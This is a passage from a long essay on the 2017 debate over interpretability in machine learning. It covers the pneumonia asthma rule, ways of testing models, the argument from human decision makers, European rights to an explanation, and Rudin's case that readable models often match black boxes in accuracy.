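The commenter reported nothing from Simard, but Simard had published his views that July in *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017). The paper is about the people who build models, whom it calls teachers, and how to make their work easier. Simard also gave a talk on the subject at a workshop during the same conference. Both are good evidence of what he thought at the time, though he may have argued something else in the debate.

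Suppose a teacher wants a program to recognise web pages about gardening. After labelling thousands of pages, the teacher decides that botanical gardens don't count. With a single large model, someone has to relabel all the pages about botanical gardens. If the teacher has built a separate part that recognises botanical gardens, the teacher only has to change how that part relates to the rest.

Simard and colleagues asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris. All of them said yes, and most thought a month would be plenty, although the game has far more possible positions than anyone could check. The researchers attribute this confidence to engineers knowing how to split the job into pieces small enough to write and test. They also asked a handful of machine learning experts whether they could teach a machine to recognise kitchen utensils in a month, and most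 were unsure.

The utensils example is out of date. Developers have since trained large models that easily recognise everyday objects, using huge amounts of data and without breaking the task into parts that people understand. But Simard and colleagues had already written that machine teaching is unnecessary where labelled data is abundant, as in computer vision, speech and predicting which links people will click on. LeCun's approach has worked best in those areas. Machine teaching was for jobs with few labelled examples, such as sorting customers' comments about a new product.

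Their argument for interpretability is mostly about debugging. When engineers retrain a single large model to correct one mistake, it may start getting other cases wrong, and they have to retest all of it without knowing where the new errors came from. In a model built from parts, the teacher can find the part that failed and correct a label, add a missing input or build another part. Each part can be a black box, as long as people understand what it is for and how it connects to the others. This is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, and it is much easier for people than reading an entire model.

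Simard and colleagues also reject the usual assumption behind held-out tests, that a model will be used on the same mix of cases it was trained on. They want a model to work like a sorting program, which should sort any list correctly. But they say that judging whether a model meets this standard and finding its errors efficiently are both difficult and beyond the scope of their paper. LeCun could fairly have replied that those are the problems testing has to solve.

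In an interview on the Microsoft Research Podcast (2019), Simard imagined teaching someone to choose a car by pointing at good and bad ones in a car park. The learner might conclude that good cars have an even second digit on the licence plate, and this might fit every example. People would normally avoid this problem by telling the learner to look at the price, crash tests and fuel consumption. The example shows why a few labels are a poor way to teach, but not that tests miss what a model has learned. A test in a different car park would expose the licence plate rule, whereas the asthma rule would pass a test on new records because the pattern holds there too.

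Machine teaching might not have prevented the asthma error. Clinical experts had chosen the 46 inputs in the pneumonia study, and asthma was a sensible one to include. The error came from training the models to predict death under the treatment each patient received. If doctors had instead labelled each patient as needing a hospital bed or not, they would have put the asthma patients in hospital, and the model would have learned to do the same. But it would also have learned the doctors' mistakes, just as a model taught by surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy would have learned to recommend it.

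### Whether a better test would have caught it

LeCun reportedly conceded only that people have to be careful in how they test. This was a small concession, because a careful enough test would have caught the asthma error. But the obvious tests would have missed it, and the best test would have put patients in danger.

Testing the model at other hospitals, as people who worry about held-out tests often recommend, would probably not have helped here. The records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and asthma patients presumably got fast, aggressive care in most of them.

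Ambrosino and colleagues planned a better check in 1995. They pointed out that all the patients in their data had been in hospital, so anyone who used the model to send people home was assuming that low-risk patients would be equally safe there. They planned to test this assumption with data that included patients treated at home. This supports LeCun's position, because they saw the general danger by thinking about where the data came from, without needing to inspect a model. But the check could still have failed, because doctors decide who goes home and would probably have sent home only the asthma patients with the mildest pneumonia, most of whom would have recovered.

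A randomised trial would have been more reliable, and Cooper and colleagues wanted one before anyone relied on the models. In the invented example, about ten of the first 50 asthma patients sent home would die, although the model predicted two or three. Anyone monitoring those patients separately would soon stop the trial, but by then several would have died to establish something their doctors could have said beforehand. More likely, the doctors would have refused to enrol asthma patients, which would have made the trial safer but left the asthma rule untested.

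A much cheaper test uses a patient's record and doesn't involve any patients. Someone changes asthma from "no" to "yes" in the record and checks whether the predicted risk goes down. This works on any black-box model that people can run, and with 46 inputs a team could try them all in an afternoon and show the results to a doctor. It is the best reply to Caruana because it finds the error without examining the model's internal workings.

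It also gives Caruana much of what he wanted. The doctor would be comparing a list of the model's responses to each input with medical knowledge, and such a list is a simple post-hoc explanation. The list would be less complete than the additive model's graphs, because a neural network may respond to asthma differently depending on the patient's other conditions. The method also doesn't carry over easily to X-rays, because doctors have no expectation about how the prediction should change when one pixel gets darker.

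Every test compares a model's output with an answer that someone considers right. The answers in the held-out records were the wrong ones to use for deciding which patients should go home. The doctors knew a better answer, but apparently nobody thought to ask them about asthma until the rule appeared.

### Flaws that readers do not suspect

The asthma rule was easy to catch. As Caruana said, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." A model could also contain errors that look reasonable, such as a curve that rises with age but too slowly, and a doctor could look at that curve without noticing the error.

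Caruana and colleagues' results give some idea of how much people can find by reading a model's curves. The lung disease and chest pain curves are the best evidence in their favour, although by then the researchers knew about asthma and had a good idea of what to look for. They also noticed that the heart rate curve had a strange shape. They found that 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero in the data and none had a rate between 40 and 120, because the hospital database had recorded normal heart rates as zero. They called this surprising, but Cooper and colleagues had explained the coding in a note to a table in 1997, in a paper Caruana co-wrote. The graph was useful because it led the researchers to check the coding.

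Jumps in the risk of death at about 67 and again at about 86 also remained unexplained. The researchers wondered whether retirement and changes in health insurance contributed to the first jump. They also wondered whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but thought the second jump might be an accident of the training. They warned that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing one input can change the curves for others. Lipton made the same point about the weight on flu vaccination. The researchers claimed only that the graphs let people raise questions that would take more work to answer.

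Large models are also harder to check. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients instead of going through all of them. They recommend sorting a large model's terms by importance. Sorting by the effect on overall accuracy will probably put a mistake that affects only a few patients near the bottom. Sorting by the largest effect on any single patient, which they also suggest, would make such mistakes easier to find.

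In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, including Caruana, studied how data scientists use these tools. They gave participants either an additive model or a popular post-hoc method, along with data in which they had planted common faults. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Doctors with less time and less training in statistics than these data scientists might well do worse.

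Research on shortcut learning raises the same question about neural networks. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but has little to do with the task. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that seemed to detect covid-19 in chest X-rays. Testing on X-rays from other hospitals exposed a problem, because the networks did much worse on them. Post-hoc methods then helped to show that the networks relied partly on features such as the text markers at the edges of the images. The researchers warned that testing at another hospital isn't enough, because some shortcuts work there too.

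Post-hoc methods are less help to someone who doesn't know what to look for. *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), a workshop at the same NIPS conference, listed finding biases in data as one reason to study what a network has learned, but its organisers acknowledged that researchers still had to show that the methods were useful in practice. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested post-hoc methods in 2022 on networks they had trained on images with planted shortcuts. The methods did badly when the user didn't know what the shortcut was, especially when it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Someone reading an additive model at least has a graph labelled "asthma", but a doctor looking at a highlighted patch on an X-ray still has to guess what about it affected the prediction.

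## Human decision makers, trust and the duty to explain

LeCun also defends black-box models by arguing that people already rely on one another without knowing how anyone's mind works. In the 2023 discussion with Topol that Cassan summarised, LeCun said that passengers "trust the cab driver's brain to do the right thing" although nobody can explain how it does so. He also said that the explanations people give for their own decisions are "mostly rationalizations". If a hospital accepts a doctor's judgement without knowing how the doctor's mind reached it, it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

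It isn't clear that LeCun said this in the 2017 debate. The reader's comment under the statistician's blog post, *now andy hear one* (2018), mentions aspirin and drug trials but no taxi driver, and the firm evidence that LeCun made the comparison comes from 2023. Others were certainly making similar arguments by the time of the symposium. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper written for that event, Lipton (2017) describes critics who ask why models should have to be interpretable when the people they replace are not. A year later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Wired that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He said that people who have to explain a decision, such as whom they hired, make up a story.

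Psychologists have good evidence that people can be unaware of what influenced their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

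LeCun told Topol that if driving were explainable, engineers could already build convincing self-driving cars, and that if medicine were, people could become doctors by reading books. His point about skill still holds, even though Waymo was running driverless taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco by then. Those cars depend heavily on networks trained on data, and nobody got them to work by asking taxi drivers to describe what they do.

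### What passengers know about drivers

A passenger can't inspect a driver's brain but still knows a lot about the driver. The driver has passed a test, will probably be hurt in any crash, and may lose a licence or go to prison for driving recklessly. The passenger also knows roughly what mistakes people make. An experienced driver may skid on ice or fall asleep, but won't mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign because it has a few stickers on it. Researchers got an image classifier to make that mistake in 2017. In *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, published some months before the debate, Knight (2017) conceded that people can't always explain their thinking but pointed out that we have intuitive ways of judging whom to trust. We develop those intuitions over a lifetime among people, and they may be badly wrong about a neural network.

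*Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?*, a blog post from the software company Galois, sets aside the idea that people are explainable and looks for another reason to trust them. A good track record can't be the whole answer, since machine learning now matches or beats people at some tasks. The post suggests that we trust people partly because we can teach them by talking to them, as a driving instructor does with a careless novice. This difference was clearer in 2017 than it is now, because people can also correct a language model in words, although a correction in one conversation usually doesn't change how the model treats anyone else.

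Lipton thinks the critics exaggerate how little people can explain. He points out that every speaker at the conference could say why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. He also suspects that even people who claim humans can't explain their actions ask others to explain theirs. He thinks it defies common sense to dismiss all explanations because people lie and their explanations are incomplete.

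The two sides are partly talking about different things. LeCun's comparison with a taxi driver is about the driver's skill, while Lipton's reply is about the driver's reasons. A driver can't explain how he recognises a cyclist in the rain, but he can explain that he took the bridge because there had been an accident in the tunnel. Lipton blames both supporters and critics of interpretability for leaving the word undefined. He writes that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but doesn't show what in the world its predictions depend on. A person isn't simple in that sense, but can often explain what a decision depended on.

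### The dispute over a double standard

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues gave a more careful version of the comparison. They reviewed evidence that human decisions are often opaque and argued that some proposals for regulating AI would hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. We expect a judge to explain a sentence by referring to the facts and the law, not by describing the activity of neurons. Zerilli and colleagues wanted algorithmic decisions to be explained in the same everyday way, rather than through a description of the system's internal architecture.

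This position is more modest than LeCun's. It would excuse a bank from explaining what each part of its network does, but the bank would still have to give an applicant reasons. It leaves open how the bank can be sure those are the real reasons.

Uwe Peters, another philosopher, replied in 2022 that human explanations can influence later decisions in a way that machine-generated ones don't, because people who give a reason for a decision often try to live up to it afterwards. Suppose a manager says that she rejected an applicant for having less than two years' experience. Even if she made this up, she will now feel some pressure to reject the next applicant with 18 months' experience, or at least to explain the exception. Her colleagues therefore learn something about how she will behave. If a separate program gives the same reason for a neural network's decision, the network will treat the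 next applicant exactly as it would have anyway. Peters warns that such explanations can mislead people, who are used to reasons that commit the speaker to something.

Peters's argument is a good objection to post-hoc explanations that merely sound like human reasons. It is much weaker against an inherently interpretable model, because the short list of rules that someone reads is the same list the model applies to the next case. People are also less consistent than the argument might suggest, and the manager may soon forget her reason.

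Models are also easier to test than people. Shen points out that someone can run a model repeatedly on the same input and get the same output, as long as they control any randomness. An auditor can therefore change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do this with a judge, who will remember the case the second time. This gives us reason to hold models and people to different standards, though for models that may sometimes mean requiring experiments that would be impossible on people, rather than more explanation.

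### Whether people trust what they can understand

People who say that a model must be interpretable for people to trust it may be predicting how users will behave, for example that doctors won't act on advice they can't understand. They may also mean that a hospital or a bank owes reasons to the people it makes decisions about. These two claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Researchers can test the prediction by watching what users do, whereas the duty to give reasons would remain even if every doctor were happy to use a black box.

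Lipton takes his title from the prediction that a doctor won't accept a model's answer without knowing why. He imagines this as the complaint of a researcher who has trained a network to find cancer. Lipton thinks the worry is reasonable but a poor foundation for a field of research. Nobody has established what the doctor wants or whether any method could provide it. If people wanted a lending model to understand what a loan is, for instance, no explanation technique would help, because the model has no such understanding. He also complains that researchers often invoke doctors without consulting them.

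In 2019 Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about a patient had driven a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, and when the model was likely to be wrong. The sample was small, but these requests are much more specific than a general demand for interpretability, and a developer could meet the second one partly by testing the model.

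LeCun seems to have disputed the prediction during the debate. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) reports him claiming that people always choose a black box with 99% accuracy over a perfectly interpretable model with 90%, and that they "just want some sort of reassurance" that the model works. This account is second-hand, and the paper also attributes to the debate a sentence from the organisers' abstract. But the claim resembles LeCun's 2023 remark that the issue is usually "more about acceptability than explainability".

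The word "always" goes too far. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) includes a study in which participants chose between a black-box model and readable rules that differed from it in accuracy. About 80% accepted the rules at a loss of up to 4% of the black box's accuracy, and roughly another 20% stopped accepting them when the loss reached 5%. Going from 99% to 90% is a relative loss of about 9%, so most of these participants might well have made the choice LeCun described, but they would give up a little accuracy for interpretability.

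Outside such surveys, people don't reliably prefer accuracy either. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) cites research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency of decision makers to distrust a model even after seeing that it predicts better than people. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. They didn't need to understand the algorithm any better. This weakens the argument for interpretability as the way to get models accepted, since a small amount of control may achieve the same result and be easier to provide.

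Acceptance is a bad goal if the model is wrong. A hospital needs doctors to follow good advice and reject bad advice, which Shen calls calibrating trust instead of maximising it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, including Hanna Wallach, who spoke on the symposium's other panel, tested whether seeing a model's internals helps people calibrate their trust. They first circulated the work in 2018, and the experiments involved 3,800 participants in total.

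In their first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Four groups had help from a linear model, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment and showed either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. All four versions made the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model looked. A fifth group worked without a model. Participants with a model guessed each prediction before seeing it, then gave their own estimate of the price.

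Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it better and were the best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely. The study also included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it put a large weight on bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who saw only the predictions, even though the weights should have made the cause easy to spot.

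The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted participants from the apartment. In a later experiment they pointed out the unusual features, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared. This suggests that a warning about unusual cases, which a developer can attach to any model, might help users more than seeing how the model works.

The participants were not property experts, and they judged one apartment at a time. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had expert knowledge and looked at a general pattern before anyone used the model on patients. The apartment experiments therefore do little to weaken Caruana's case for inspecting a model during development, but they undermine the hope that a developer can make a model safer simply by showing users how it works.

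### Why accuracy is not a reason

LeCun's arguments against the need for interpretability are weakest on accountability. Liang had touched on this in 2015, when he spoke of explaining systems to the rest of the world. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan using a model that was correct on 95% of past loans in a held-out test. The applicant can't tell from this whether the model is wrong about her. If the bank tells her that it refused because of an unpaid debt of €4,000, she can check, and may discover that the debt belongs to someone with the same name. A model with 99% accuracy would make fewer such mistakes, but she still couldn't correct one without being given a reason.

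Even a correct prediction may not justify a decision based on it. Barry and Charpentier discuss the Norris case of 1983, a class action in the United States over retirement plans that paid women less each month than men. Women do live longer on average, so the calculation was statistically sound, but the court held that "even a true generalization about class cannot justify class-based treatment". The case was about discrimination, and understanding how the plans worked took no machine learning expertise. But a woman who couldn't discover that her sex had affected her payments would have had trouble bringing the case.

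Barry and Charpentier discuss the use of credit scores in American insurance. Insurers found that the scores predicted losses well, with low scorers costing them more, but regulators still wanted to know why. Insurers said that people who are careful with money are also careful in general. Critics replied that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have an accident, and that the difference came from people's economic situation. If the critics were right, insurers were charging people more for being poor. Another accuracy test could not have settled the argument, because both sides agreed that the scores predicted losses.

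Reading the insurers' model wouldn't have settled whether using credit scores was fair either. Everyone knew the credit score was an input, but they needed research into why it was associated with claims. People can use interpretability to learn which facts a decision depends on, but they may need other information to judge whether using those facts is fair.

An institution can also give some reasons without using an inherently interpretable model. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies tell people what would have changed a decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and that it would have agreed if she had earned £45,000. The bank can find the £45,000 figure by running a black-box model on altered versions of her application.

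Such explanations, known as counterfactual explanations, are useful when an applicant wants to correct an error or improve her chances. But the bank can also use them to mislead her. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have got her the loan, the bank can mention the income and omit the postcode. Some models also use data that don't provide meaningful reasons. Barry and Charpentier mention research that predicts car accidents from satellite images of drivers' homes. A driver would learn little from being told that her premium would fall if certain pixels were lighter.

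### Rights to an explanation in European law

When the debate took place, European lawyers were already arguing over whether people had a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, was due to apply from May 2018. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had written in 2016 that the GDPR would create such a right. Lipton noted that machine learning researchers usually knew of the law only through Goodman and Flaxman's paper, and that the law's meaning was still in dispute.

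Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The phrase appears in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company fully automates certain important decisions. Wachter and her co-authors took this to mean a general description of how the system works, which a company could write before making any decisions. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later that year, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

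The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, but the company resisted, citing trade secrets.

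The court held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach its result. The company must explain these in a form they can understand, and a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company might only need to tell a customer how much the outcome would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

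The ruling offers only limited support for Caruana's side. A company could publish every weight in a linear model and still break the law if customers couldn't understand them, whereas a good post-hoc explanation of a black box might be enough to comply. The law also offers little support for LeCun's side, because customers are entitled to an explanation however well the system performs in tests.

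The GDPR right applies only to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. In December 2023 the court interpreted this broadly, holding that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the organisation doesn't have to explain the model's internal workings.

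When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set Article 86 to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on these high-risk systems to as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the right to an explanation depends on that classification.

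## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Companies could meet such legal duties without losing accuracy if readable models predicted as well as black boxes. LeCun reportedly said in the debate that people always choose the more accurate black box, which assumes that readable models predict less well. In *now andy hear one*, a statistician also understood him to prefer good prediction to good interpretability.

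Caruana partly agreed. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, a talk from four months before the debate, Caruana (2017) said that "often a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". He repeated the sentence a year after the debate in the abstract of *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, where he also wrote that the trade-off limits the accuracy of models that people can safely use in health care. But he thought researchers could sometimes avoid it, as he had with additive models on hospital records. He and LeCun therefore differed mainly over how often interpretability reduces accuracy and by how much.

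In *LeCun vs Rahimi*, a press article about the quarrel over alchemy, Peng (2017) described the choice in the same way, asking whether people want effective models without clear theoretical explanations or simpler, transparent ones that work less well.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme with a chart that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin criticises this chart, which has no scale on its axes and isn't based on data.

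### The surgeon and the robot

Defenders of black boxes often use surgery as an example. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin describe one such case in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2018, a year after the debate, the presenters asked the audience to imagine that they had cancer and needed an operation. They could choose a human surgeon, who could explain everything about the operation but had a 15% chance of killing them, or a robot, which had only a 2% chance of failure but would answer no questions. All but one of those who voted chose the robot.

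Hinton asked a similar question on Twitter in February 2020. He compared a hypothetical black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients with a human surgeon who cures 80%, the same figures as in Mayo's example, and asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

If the rates are right, so was the audience. Out of 1,000 patients, the human surgeon would lose 150 and the robot 20, and an explanation is hardly worth 130 lives. But a real patient would need to know who had measured the rates, and on which patients. Suppose the robot has mostly done easy operations:

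| Surgeon | Deaths in easier operations | Deaths in harder operations | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 12 of 960 (1.25%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Human | 1 of 100 (1%) | 149 of 900 (16.6%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

These invented figures give the same overall rates as in the workshop, yet both kinds of patient would be safer with the human. A randomised trial would prevent this mistake, but a mix of easy and hard cases can also distort a test score. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a model for fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases.

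Even a correct average may not apply to a particular patient. Rudin and Radin ask how someone with a blood clotting disorder would tell the robot about it. The workshop's figures were death rates, whereas developers of medical models often have only a measure of accuracy. Hatherley (2025) argues in *Data over dialogue* that accuracy is not enough to show that patients will do better.

The story also leaves out the possibility of a robot that is both accurate and able to explain its decisions. Rudin, Chen and colleagues argue that building one would make the dilemma "moot", and they see no reason why it should be a worse surgeon. But a patient who needs the operation now can't wait for it to be built. Their evidence is also indirect, since it comes largely from networks that classify images, such as photographs of birds, which is a very different task from removing a tumour.

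Hinton's question about the law is easier to answer. Rudin suggests banning black boxes only for certain high-stakes decisions, and only when an interpretable model performs equally well. Hinton's AI surgeon would be legal under this rule until someone built an interpretable one that also cured 90% of patients.

### The credit challenge

The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the organisers launched at the symposium, let researchers look for the trade-off in real data. FICO ran it with Google and academics from several universities, and released anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their home. Entrants had to use 23 facts about each applicant to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and then explain the predictions.

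*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry by Rudin's team, most of whom were at Duke. The team noticed that each of the 23 facts already meant something to a person, and that most algorithms perform about equally well on such data. So they decided to build a model that people could read in full.

They sorted the facts into ten groups. Each group is a small model that adds up points and converts the total into a probability of default. The full model then combines the ten results into a final probability. For one demonstration applicant, the final probability is 95.2%. A user can see that the largest contributions come from the applicant's late payments (1.973 points) and how long the accounts have been open (1.947 points), and can open either group to check the sum.

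FICO wanted some facts to affect the predicted risk in only one direction. If a higher value should mean a lower risk, the model might add separate points to the risk for values below 10, below 50 and below 75. Someone with a value of 5 gets all three sets of points, and someone with 60 gets only the last. The training program can't make any of these points negative, so a higher value can never increase the predicted risk.

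Chen and colleagues averaged results over five random splits of the data and found that their model was as accurate as other common methods, including neural networks. According to Rudin and Radin, simple statistical models and deep networks differed by less than one percentage point on these data, a gap small enough to be due to chance. All the models were right about somewhat more than 70% of applicants.

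FICO gave the team a special award for its fully transparent model, while the main prize went to Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei of IBM, whose program learns short sets of readable rules. Rudin writes that the organisers hadn't expected anyone to build a fully transparent model, and she and Radin describe a single team that ignored the instructions. IBM's success makes that account a little too simple, but it also strengthens Rudin's argument.

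This is only one data set, and a company may have reasons other than accuracy to prefer a black box. Chen and colleagues suspected that FICO wouldn't want to publish a model like theirs because competitors could copy it, and that their work had served FICO's customers more than FICO.

Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Shorter forms are also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake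 (1 − 0.99^130).

But COMPAS is weaker evidence than the credit challenge. Rudin says experts designed COMPAS by hand and people could interpret it if its owner published it. Matching COMPAS therefore doesn't show that a simple model can match a complex one. However, she adds that standard machine learning methods also do about equally well on this task.

Rudin goes further and argues that interpretability often improves accuracy. She once worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and accounts that went back to the 1890s. She told Quanta Magazine (2023) that her team turned these records into tiny models that the power company could understand. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions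 about where the data came from, and trying again. This fits Caruana's experience with the strange heart rate curve. Benchmarks that keep the data fixed can't measure such gains, but Rudin doesn't report what the same team would have achieved by debugging a black box.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin also has a general argument for expecting accurate, readable models in many fields. It starts from the observation that a data set usually has many good models. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as good as the best:

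R(F, f\*, ε) = {f ∈ F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f\*) + ε}

Here F is the set of models being considered, and f\* is the best of them or another model chosen for comparison. Loss(f) measures how badly a model f does on the training data, and ε is the extra loss people will accept. If the best model gets 20% of the bank's old loans wrong and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that gets at most 21% wrong.

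Rudin, Chen and colleagues explain why a large set probably contains a simple model, based on work by Lesia Semenova, one of the co-authors:

1. Suppose the set is so large that it contains some complex model together with every model that behaves nearly the same way.
2. Suppose also that for any complex model there is a simple one that behaves nearly the same way, as a decision tree can closely follow a complicated curve by cutting it into steps.
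3. Then the simple model that imitates the complex model in step 1 must itself be in the set.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is plausible when the data are 23 meaningful facts about a borrower. But a short list of rules can't closely imitate a network that recognises faces from millions of pixels. The smaller the set, the closer the imitation has to be. The argument also only shows that a simple model exists. Finding the best one can be very hard, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

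Measuring a Rashomon set directly is difficult, so Semenova and her co-authors suggest a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms get similar scores on the same data, the set is probably large, and it is worth looking for a simple model. On the FICO data, very different algorithms get very similar scores, so the set is probably large there.

Noise may be the reason. Whether someone repays a loan depends on illnesses and redundancies that nobody recorded when the person applied, so every method soon reaches the same limit on accuracy. In 2023 Semenova, Rudin and others argued that noisier outcomes tend to produce larger Rashomon sets. The statistician had already written, after the debate, that modern machine learning easily beats older statistical methods when the signal is strong compared with the noise. If this is right, readable models should do best on problems like Rudin's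 examples from credit and crime, and those examples are a poor guide to problems where an excellent model could be right almost every time.

Rudin's own method includes a trade-off too. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors on the training data by at least one percentage point. Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, but they deny that interpretable models in general do, because an interpretable model needn't be tiny. They also think comparisons often use outdated methods for building small models. On one classic test problem, a standard decision tree algorithm from 1984 produced a tree with 16 endpoints that was right 69% of the time, while a modern program found one with nine endpoints that was right 73% of the time.

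Rashomon sets also matter to the argument about testing because models with nearly the same score can disagree about who gets a loan, and may behave differently when conditions change. If correcting the asthma curve in the pneumonia model lowers its score only slightly, the dangerous and corrected versions are both in the Rashomon set. A hospital could then choose the corrected version with almost no loss of measured accuracy.

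### Images and language

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data, in which each column means something by itself, such as age or income. The evidence has held up fairly well for data of this kind. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular data sets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But black-box models are improving. The same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a stronger version of their 2022 model TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It clearly outperformed boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 rows.

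The Skeptric blogger found Rudin's work interesting but objected in *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020) that she and Radin exaggerated in claiming that interpretable models always work as well as black boxes. Rudin is more careful in her longer papers. She, Chen and colleagues agree that neural networks have an advantage on what they call raw data, such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little.

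For images, they recommend networks that people can partly interpret. Rudin's group built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It might match the head to that of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, do the same for the throat and feathers, and then add up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from.

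These comparisons determine the network's answer, so they are more than a post-hoc explanation. But another network layer computes how similar two heads are, and people can't read that layer. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice, or ordinary image compression, could cause such a network to produce similarity ratings that made no sense to a person. Rudin can say that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy here partly because she accepts a looser kind of interpretability than in the credit model, where anyone can check every sum.

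Language is a harder case still, because no model that people can read in full comes close to a large language model at answering questions or writing code. In 2025 Chung-En Sun and colleagues trained language models to pass their results through a layer of named concepts, and the models matched black boxes at sorting texts into categories. People can read that layer, but not the large network that feeds it. Researchers have also made small language models easier to trace by removing most of their connections, but the models lost some ability. On language, then, LeCun was right that people have to choose between interpretability and accuracy.

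Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A company selling credit scores might have to report that an interpretable model is about as accurate as its own, while a company selling a chatbot could easily show that no interpretable model can do the task.

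## How the debate was received

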